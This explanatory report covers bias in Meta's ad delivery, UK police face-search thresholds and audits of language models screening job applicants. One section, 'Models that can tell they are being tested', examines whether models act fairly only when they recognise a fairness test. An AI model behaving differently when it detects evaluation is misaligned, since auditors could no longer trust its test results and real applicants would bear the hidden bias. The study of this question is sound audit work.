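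The system measures the variance while an advertisement is running and multiplies the advertisement's bids to correct it. In the auction example, multiplying the careers site's bid for the woman by 1.3 would raise it to 26 cents, and she would see the careers advertisement. Multiplying its bid for the man by 0.85 would lower it to 17 cents, and he would see the shop's advertisement instead. Either change makes the shares more equal, but the second does so by showing the careers advertisement to neither person. Researchers call this "levelling down", and the settlement does not prohibit it.

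In their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was usually below 5% even without the system. The advertisements with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The two versions were shown to separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so differences in competition may have affected individual pairs.

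The researchers also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's method. So at least part of the extra cost came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

The settlement's measure has other weaknesses. It counts views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, however many views it gets. In a sample of political advertisements, the 19% with the most views accounted for 79% of all views, so a platform could leave most views uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta has done this. Meta pays the outside reviewer who checks compliance, and the reviewer works from totals that Meta supplies.

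Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, where the settlement's targets do not apply. In the audit, the audience for a hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% Black when the advertisement was labelled as employment or credit, and 43–44% Black when it was labelled as housing. The correction therefore appears to be weaker for jobs than for housing, although this test used a single advertisement, which was not for a job, and measured race rather than sex.

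### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European complaints about Facebook's job advertisements began with experiments by Global Witness, a British campaign group. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the group ran them in six countries, including the Netherlands, France and India, and found that advertisements for mechanics were shown mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

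On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in indirect sex discrimination (MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Indirect discrimination, like disparate impact in US law, does not require intent. The institute held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate and told it to revise the algorithm. Placing the burden of proof on Meta matters because outsiders cannot inspect its predictions or the rival bids.

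Berty Bannor, a lawyer for Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organisation that brought the case, described the hearing in October 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Bannor said Meta acknowledged that its algorithm used data such as age, sex, location and interests to decide who saw which advertisement. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the experiments had also shown differences by age. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

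France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, similarly ruled on 10 October 2025 that Meta's system treated Facebook users differently because of their sex and that this was indirect discrimination. Anadolu Ajansı reports that it gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling in November (Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

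### Responsibility when nobody chose the outcome

In the auction example, the careers site asked for adults of both sexes, the shop wanted customers, and the platform gave each view to the most valuable bid. This could result in fewer women seeing the careers advertisement without any of them wanting that. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore warn regulators not to infer intent from such an outcome. They also doubt that publishing the algorithm would have revealed the problem, because readers would probably have found only a reasonable-looking rule for keeping advertisers' costs down.

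The careers site could do little to correct the gap. Facebook showed advertisers an average suggested bid for their whole audience, so they had to look for the difference in bids between men and women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run a campaign for one sex, which would have let them set separate budgets, Facebook refused it and cited federal law on employment discrimination. The rule that stops employers from excluding women therefore also stops them from spending more to reach women.

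Platforms can argue that they only carry out advertisers' instructions. Bannor says they justify their use of personal data on the grounds that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click. According to Ali and colleagues, when the US housing department sued Facebook over housing advertisements, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. Their experiments then provided some evidence that it did. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from liability for what others publish, and it is unclear whether Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, applies to advertising platforms.

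In a 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues found that Facebook skewed delivery even when the advertiser asked only for the widest reach. They argue that a platform may be responsible even when the advertiser asks for applicants, because the platform controls how it pursues that objective. This argument is most persuasive when the platform's own predictions cause the gap, as with the invisible pictures. When rival bids cause it, the platform can reply that the shop has a legitimate reason to pay more to reach women. Yet only the platform sees all the bids, and it can change who wins, as it does with the variance reduction system.

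The Dutch institute similarly held that Meta had a duty of care towards users and should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto (2025), *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That duty applies whether bids or predictions caused the gap. Under the US Justice Department's 2026 position on Title VII, the cause does matter, because a gap caused by a shop's bids is poor evidence that anyone was likely to have discriminated on purpose.

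Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms let advertisers choose to distribute a campaign equally between groups. If women cost more to reach, the advertiser must pay more, the platform must accept less revenue, or fewer people will see the advertisement. Meta's system passed the cost to advertisers, and Meta did not tell them how the system had changed their bids.

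## British police face search and a trade-off that was not disclosed

Meta's correction raised advertisers' costs without their knowledge. British police chiefs made a more consequential choice and did not announce it. In September 2024 they learned that their national face search tool suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the tool's threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the disparity, but reversed the change a month later because forces were getting fewer leads. Internal documents record the decision and the reasons for it.

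### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Police use face search when they have a picture of someone they cannot name, usually from a security camera, a phone or social media. A neural network converts the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. During training, developers adjust the network until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software compares the list from the police picture with the list for every photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.

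One common method scales every list to the same length, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. Suppose each face has only two numbers and the police picture gives (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph in the database | Its numbers | Similarity to the police picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60 |

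The search returns only photograph 1 at a threshold of 0.9, but also returns photograph 2 at 0.7. Without a threshold, it returns the most similar faces however weak the resemblance, so the operator gets candidates even when the wanted person is not in the database.

The same threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. Suppose a network was trained on few faces from group B and learned less about what distinguishes its members. Pairs of different people in group B will then tend to get higher similarity scores than such pairs in group A. In the invented example below, these scores average 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. Each search compares a face with 30,000 photographs of other people from the same group. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1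 − (1 − q)^N, where *q* is the chance that one comparison exceeds the threshold and *N* is the number of comparisons.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one comparison exceeds 0.8 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 294,000 |
| Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Searches with a false match, threshold 0.9 | 0.003% | 0.06% |

A small difference in average scores produces an elevenfold difference in false matches because only extreme scores count as matches. Raising the threshold to 0.9 almost eliminates the gap in percentage points, but group B's false match rate is then 19 times group A's. A ratio between groups is therefore a poor guide to how many people are at risk unless the rates are also known.

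### Unbalanced photographs

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew wide attention to unequal accuracy in face classification. They tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, whom standard test photographs under-represented, but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Unbalanced training data is a plausible explanation for the errors, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm it because they could not inspect the companies' training photographs.

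Classifying someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that *Gender Shades* prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to study group differences in face matching in 2019. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) reports that NIST found false positive rates could differ between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. A developer can collect missing photographs, unlike the missing history in a thin credit file.

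Large ratios between groups' false positive rates persist even in the best systems. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a seller of face comparison software, cites research on the algorithm that performed best as of March 2025. Its false positive rate for women from West Africa older than 65 was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. As in the example, a ratio this large can occur even when both groups have very few errors.

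### Testing the police tool

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, and police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The searches use Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 software, released in 2020. The Home Office commissioned the UK's national measurement institute to test the software.

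The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not. The false positive figures below give the share of searches for volunteers not in the database that returned anyone above the threshold. The last two columns give the share of searches for volunteers in the database that found the right person.

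| | False positives, 0.7 | False positives, 0.8 | False positives, 0.85 | Right person found, 0.8 | Right person found, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
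| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would return at least one wrong person, compared with four for Black men and one for White women. The combined figure for Black people does not show this difference between the sexes. False positive rates also varied with age, ranging from 2.2% to 5.2% in the groups under 42 but only 0.1% among older people.

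How often a result is wrong depends on both these rates and how often the wanted person is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for White women, and one woman in ten is in the database.

| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| In the database, and found | 99 | 99 |
| Not in the database, but the search returned somebody | 89 | 1 |
| Share of these results with only wrong people | 47% | 1% |

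If half the women were in the database, the shares would be 9% and 0.1%. A result for a Black woman could therefore badly mislead an officer who has learned to trust results for White suspects.

Raising the threshold to 0.85 removed most false positives and left differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. At 0.9, there were no false positives in any group. But the search then missed more people who were in the database, and it missed Black people most often. Victims of crimes committed by those people would lose a lead, so even a threshold with no false positives has unequal effects.

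The ratios between groups, including "a hundred times more likely", are very rough estimates. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the 95% confidence interval for their 9.9% rate runs from about 5% to 15%. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if one volunteer accounted for all the false matches in that group. The difference between White people and the other two groups is still far too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

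The test also differed from real police searches. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, although most had uncontrolled lighting. The real database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, which creates more chances for a false match. Its ethnic make-up also differs, so the laboratory percentages do not translate directly into error rates for police searches.

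### Who bears the cost of a false match

A false match harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the picture, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex. The wrongly matched person may become a suspect. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that the database includes many people whom police arrested but never charged.

The laboratory estimated who would appear in false results by weighting its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. The table combines the laboratory's figures for men and women. It covers searches for people who were not in the database and counts only the highest-scoring candidate from each search.

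| | Share of arrests | Share of false candidates, no threshold | Share of false candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 8% | 23% | 31% |
| Black | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| White | 82% | 63% | 43% |

The balanced test database probably explains much of the excess seen without a threshold, because it contained far more Asian and Black people than expected from the arrest figures. The further shift at 0.7 comes from the algorithm, since false matches for Asian and Black people are more likely to score above the threshold. The threshold also reduced the share of searches that returned a false candidate from 100% to 13%. False results became rarer for every group, though the remaining ones were less equally distributed.

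The laboratory points out that the choice of whom to search for can matter even more than the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of false candidates when every group had the same number of searches. When the number of searches for each group was based on arrest figures, they made up 9%, because police arrest relatively few women.

### Who knew, and when

Several of the dates below come from *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. Others come from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces. Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of the human rights group Liberty, and the Guardian obtained these documents for Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

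| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than men, and differences between racial groups |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions the laboratory's test |
| March 2024 | The Home Office receives draft findings of potential bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the findings; the NPCC then raises the threshold and reverses this the following month |
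| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police about how they used data. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told". Another oversight post, that of biometrics commissioner, was vacant for part of this time. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* notes that it had been empty for almost a year before William Webster took it up on 1 November 2025.

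Technical reports take time to prepare, but police had already published similar work promptly. The laboratory's report on a different algorithm, tested for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, is dated March 2023, and Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) appeared on the police website on 5 April. Early findings can also be wrong, but by autumn 2024 the NPCC considered the findings on the national tool reliable enough to change the threshold.

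The Home Office eventually published the report alongside a consultation on using face recognition more widely. Its summary acknowledged that the tool was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances", but gave no error rates for those groups.

### Lost leads or avoided errors?

The NPCC documents acknowledge that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias". They also record that the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and that forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results "of limited benefit". Those complaints led to the reversal.

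The forces' concern was legitimate, because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads they lost, since a potential match may be the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications only from 99.8% to 91.9%. If police pictures had been as clear as the volunteers' photographs, and both police thresholds had been within that range, most of the lost results would not have included the right person.

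Police pictures are often much worse. Poor images lower the scores of true matches, so the higher threshold may have removed many of those too. In Scotland, a review found that a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face search, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2*. Police chiefs could have measured how many true matches were lost by rerunning a sample of solved cases at both thresholds and counting the confirmed suspects found at each.

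The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold police were using. The Home Office did disclose that, at the setting police used, the search found the right person over 99% of the time when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rates differed sharply between groups.

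Choosing a threshold for a given algorithm involves a value conflict, since police want to find offenders and people in the database want police to leave them alone. Using outdated software made the conflict worse. Cognitec had released several newer versions by the time of the test, and the Home Office has since bought an algorithm that did better on both aims when the laboratory tested it. At least part of the disparity was therefore avoidable, because it came from continuing to use an old product.

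### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office emphasises that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. The department says these safeguards were in place before the test and that police have since reissued the guidance. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results do not show how many false matches these checks catch.

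The checks are a reasonable safeguard, but they depend on the software. The operator has to compare a picture, perhaps a blurred one, with faces the software selected because they look like it. Telling a suspect from a close lookalike is much harder than telling two random people apart. If the software returns wrong candidates far more often for Black women than for White women, the operator has more chances to make a mistake about Black women, even when equally careful with both groups.

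In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its inspection of these searches. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough checks. Forces did not always record their use of the tool, and they had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Earlier, when the laboratory's report came out, the APCC, which represents the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

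The Home Office also cites the replacement algorithm, apparently made by the company Idemia. Biometric Update reports that in the laboratory's test, the algorithm found the right person every time and produced no false positives in any group across a range of thresholds. This is much better than Cognitec's performance, but the test cannot rule out rare errors. For example, if it included 600 searches for Black women who were not in the database, zero false positives would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

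The government says police "can" use the new algorithm at settings with no statistically significant bias. The old algorithm also had a setting with no false positives, and police chiefs gave up a stricter threshold when it produced fewer leads. In its letter *Facial recognition technology* (March 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to use the settings with no significant bias or could choose others.

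### Use and alleged wrongful arrests in 2026

Police continued to use the Cognitec algorithm after its bias became public. On 12 February, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told Parliament that operational testing of the replacement would begin "in the coming months" (*Biometrics*, Hanson, 2026). In March, the committee inferred that forces outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm, and asked when it would be fully replaced. According to CaraComp, UK police carried out 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. None of these statements gives a date for full replacement.

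According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because forces kept incomplete records and an officer may not know that a search caused a mistake. The committee's letter cites allegations that police wrongly arrested men from minority ethnic groups after face recognition errors. One case came after the laboratory's report was published, and the letter cites a news story about an Asian man arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. The committee did not specify which software produced the matches, so the allegations do not establish that the Cognitec algorithm caused a wrongful arrest. The committee asked the Home Office how it tracked such cases and how many there had been.

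### What disclosure would have changed

Earlier publication would have let outsiders challenge the threshold while police chiefs were still deciding on it. The ICO could have asked why a reduction in bias lasted only a month, and researchers could have asked how many of the lost leads were real. When publication came, the ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarification within a day, and by then the Home Office had already requested the inspection that later found inadequate checks. At 25,000 searches a month, police would have run more than 300,000 between October 2024 and publication.

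Disclosure within the police could have helped too. An operator who knew the figures for Black women could have demanded stronger supporting evidence before passing on a match. Forces may also act on problems they learn about. Essex Police, for example, paused its use of live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

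Publishing the error rates would not have reduced them. Police kept using the algorithm for months after December 2025, despite calls from Liberty (2025) to stop the rollout of face recognition until there were stronger safeguards. Publication also could not have settled how many offenders police would have to miss before questioning one innocent person was justified. Even knowing all the figures, reasonable people could have preferred the lower threshold, particularly for murder or child abuse cases, where officers have more time to check each candidate.

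Figures for whole groups are also of limited use to an individual. Someone questioned by police after a false match needs to know that a search suggested their name, which threshold the operator used and who checked the result. Where a force kept no record of the search, publishing the laboratory's report would not have supplied those details. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government promised legislation and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body would need individual search logs and minutes of threshold decisions, as well as test results, to investigate a case like this one.

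## Language models that screen job applicants

A job applicant whom software ranks too low usually gets a standard rejection or no reply, and cannot tell whether a person read the application. Researchers rarely get access to employers' systems, so they use fictitious applications to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these audits found bias against women or Black applicants, some found bias in their favour, and some found hardly any bias.

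### From one company's records to general text

In 2014 Amazon began building a program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the developers trained it on résumés the company received over ten years, mostly from men. The program learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the program to ignore those terms but could not rule out that it would find other proxies for sex. The company disbanded the team by early 2017 and told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

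Amazon's program, like the British medical school's in the 1980s, got its bias from one organisation's records. A language model can screen applicants without any such records. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of general text, from which it learns statistical associations, including ones between names, groups and occupations. They then give it further training, often called alignment training. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model so that it more often produces the kind of answer people prefer. An employer can then give the model a job posting, a résumé and a written instruction, and ask for a decision.

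Alignment training can affect bias in several ways. In the invented example below, associations in the text initially lower a Black applicant's score by 2 points out of 100, whether a name or a dialect suggests the applicant's race.

| | Effect of a name | Effect of dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | −2 | −2 |
| Afterwards, if training weakens the bias | −1 | −1 |
| Afterwards, if training hides the bias | 0 | −2 |
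| Afterwards, if training reverses the bias for names | +1 | −2 |

An audit that varied only names would find no bias in the third row and a bias in favour of Black applicants in the fourth. In both cases, dialect would disadvantage applicants as much as before.

### Thousands of identical pairs

Economists developed the paired-résumé audit to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Because researchers control the résumés' contents, they can rule out differences in qualifications as the cause.

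In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time.

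Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. The usual test statistic for such pairs is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

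Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The table gives results for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Release | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 in favour of White-coded names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black-coded names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 in favour of Black-coded names |
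| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first reversed the bias in the original text and then, as techniques improved, brought models closer to neutrality. This remains a hypothesis because the study includes only one model from 2023 and developers changed much more than alignment training between releases. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B came from the same company four months apart, yet only the smaller one had a significant gap by race. A direct test would be to run the same audit on one model before and after alignment training.

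The average gap also does not show how often a name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Combined with the 3.01-point gap, this implies that it advanced only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 pairs and only the White-named candidate in about 1,460. An employer using this model would therefore have rejected many Black-named and White-named candidates whom it would have interviewed under another name, and the same could happen with a model that had no average gap.

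### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model might treat applicants equally in an obvious fairness test but unequally in ordinary use. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested this with 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study followed up research on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

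The researchers used 12 basic profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put different names on them. The models rated each applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. Some rankings were transparent tests, with four identical profiles under names suggesting different races. In the disguised tests, the four profiles differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that every group had equally strong profiles overall.

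The models ranked all four applicants equally in every transparent test. When the researchers later showed a model the same request and asked about its purpose, 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. But the models also gave equal ranks to profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The ties therefore do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. A tie is also a reasonable answer when the candidates are equally qualified.

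Disguised tests produced no ties, and the models labeled a request as a fairness test on their own only 2% of the time. When the researchers gave them a list of possible purposes, the rate rose to 70%. But the rate was 74% for similar requests that didn't compare groups, so the list probably prompted that answer.

Vohra and Ravikiran had planned 36 comparisons between demographic groups. With that many tests, about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so they applied a correction for multiple testing. None of the 36 remained significant. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant after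 the correction.

These results limit how large the bias could be, but they do not prove that there is none. After adding 12,000 places to the disguised hiring rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty larger than about 0.05 positions in a list of four. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. They also tested their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

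An applicant's place in the list affected their ranking at least as much as any demographic characteristic. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two effects was not significant. An employer that lists candidates alphabetically or in order of application could therefore give some an advantage unrelated to their qualifications.

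### Salaries, descriptions and the order of résumés

Two audits from November 2026 varied more than the applicant's name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the versions differed in name, title, pronouns, memberships and the words describing the candidate. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Five models estimated a suitable salary, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training.

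Every model gave male versions higher average salary estimates in both roles. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 1.0% to 2.8% of the average for women. Differences by race varied much more between models. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant with GPT-3.5 and none were with Llama.

The salary gap could come from the candidate's sex or from the descriptions. To separate these two causes, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also combined male names, titles and pronouns with the descriptions written for women, and female ones with the descriptions written for men. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimated by the ordinary recruiter. GPT-3.5 was no longer available for this experiment.

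| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Descriptions written for men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For the senior expert, the effect of the name, title and pronouns was significant only with Llama, while the descriptions mattered with every model. An effect of descriptions is less clearly discriminatory, since a recruiter might reasonably pay more for a "business leader". But if people tend to describe women as warm and men as decisive when their work is the same, a model that favors candidates described as decisive will disadvantage women. The descriptions in the experiment were deliberately stereotyped, so real résumés might produce a smaller gap.

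Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four other models on résumés for 14 jobs in India. They compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no statistically significant association between surname group and scores or shortlisting. Some individual scores differed sharply, as when one model gave the same technology résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". However, the researchers chose such examples after seeing the results, and some differences went in the opposite direction.

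They also had the models compare a stronger résumé with a weaker one in both orders. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite, an advantage for first-listed candidates. The two studies used different models and tasks, so an employer cannot assume which position a model will favor. The employer could run each comparison in both orders and send inconsistent results to a recruiter.

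### Why the audits disagree

A yes-or-no answer changes only when a candidate is close to the borderline, so it can hide a difference that would show up in a score or a salary. In one case reported by Roy and colleagues, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. If a name lowered a score by two points, an audit of shortlisting decisions might show no gap for this job but a clear one for a job with many borderline candidates. The salary gap found by Keita and colleagues is therefore compatible with equal shortlisting.

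The choice of models also affects the results. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both studies that included it, and the models in the salary experiment were mostly small or old. Age does not explain all the differences, however, since Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black-coded names by 1.04 points in the 14-model audit but was also one of the five models across which Vohra and Ravikiran found no average gap. The other four models could have offset its preference, or the results could depend on the profiles, since one study used candidates written for thousands of advertisements and the other used 12 hiring profiles.

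Short, artificial prompts may also misrepresent how models behave in actual use. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, four times the largest racial gap in the 14-model audit.

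Recent models showed small or undetectable racial gaps in most tests that varied only names. The audits as a whole support neither a general claim that language models discriminate against Black applicants or women nor one that alignment training has solved the problem. An employer would still need to test its own model with its own prompt, jobs and output, because changing any of these could change the result.

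### Dialect and implicit associations

A name is only one clue to a person's background. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared texts in African American English with texts of the same meaning in Standardized American English. They asked models what the writer was like or what job the writer had, without mentioning race. For each trait or job *x*, they calculated the average over all pairs of:

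log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standardized American English) ]

A positive value means the model associates *x* more strongly with speakers of African American English. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and more negative traits. When the researchers asked the models directly about Black people, the newer models gave much more positive answers. Training on human feedback appeared to have reduced open prejudice but had no clear effect on prejudice against the dialect, as in the third row of the invented example above.

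These models are now old, and many of the texts came from Twitter. People usually write résumés in standard English, so dialect is more likely to matter in a recorded interview or a conversation with a recruiting chatbot. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, 2025) found negative associations with dialect speakers in every model tested, and the models' decisions reflected them. The bias was stronger when a prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when it included text written in the dialect, the reverse of the American pattern. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about regional German speech.

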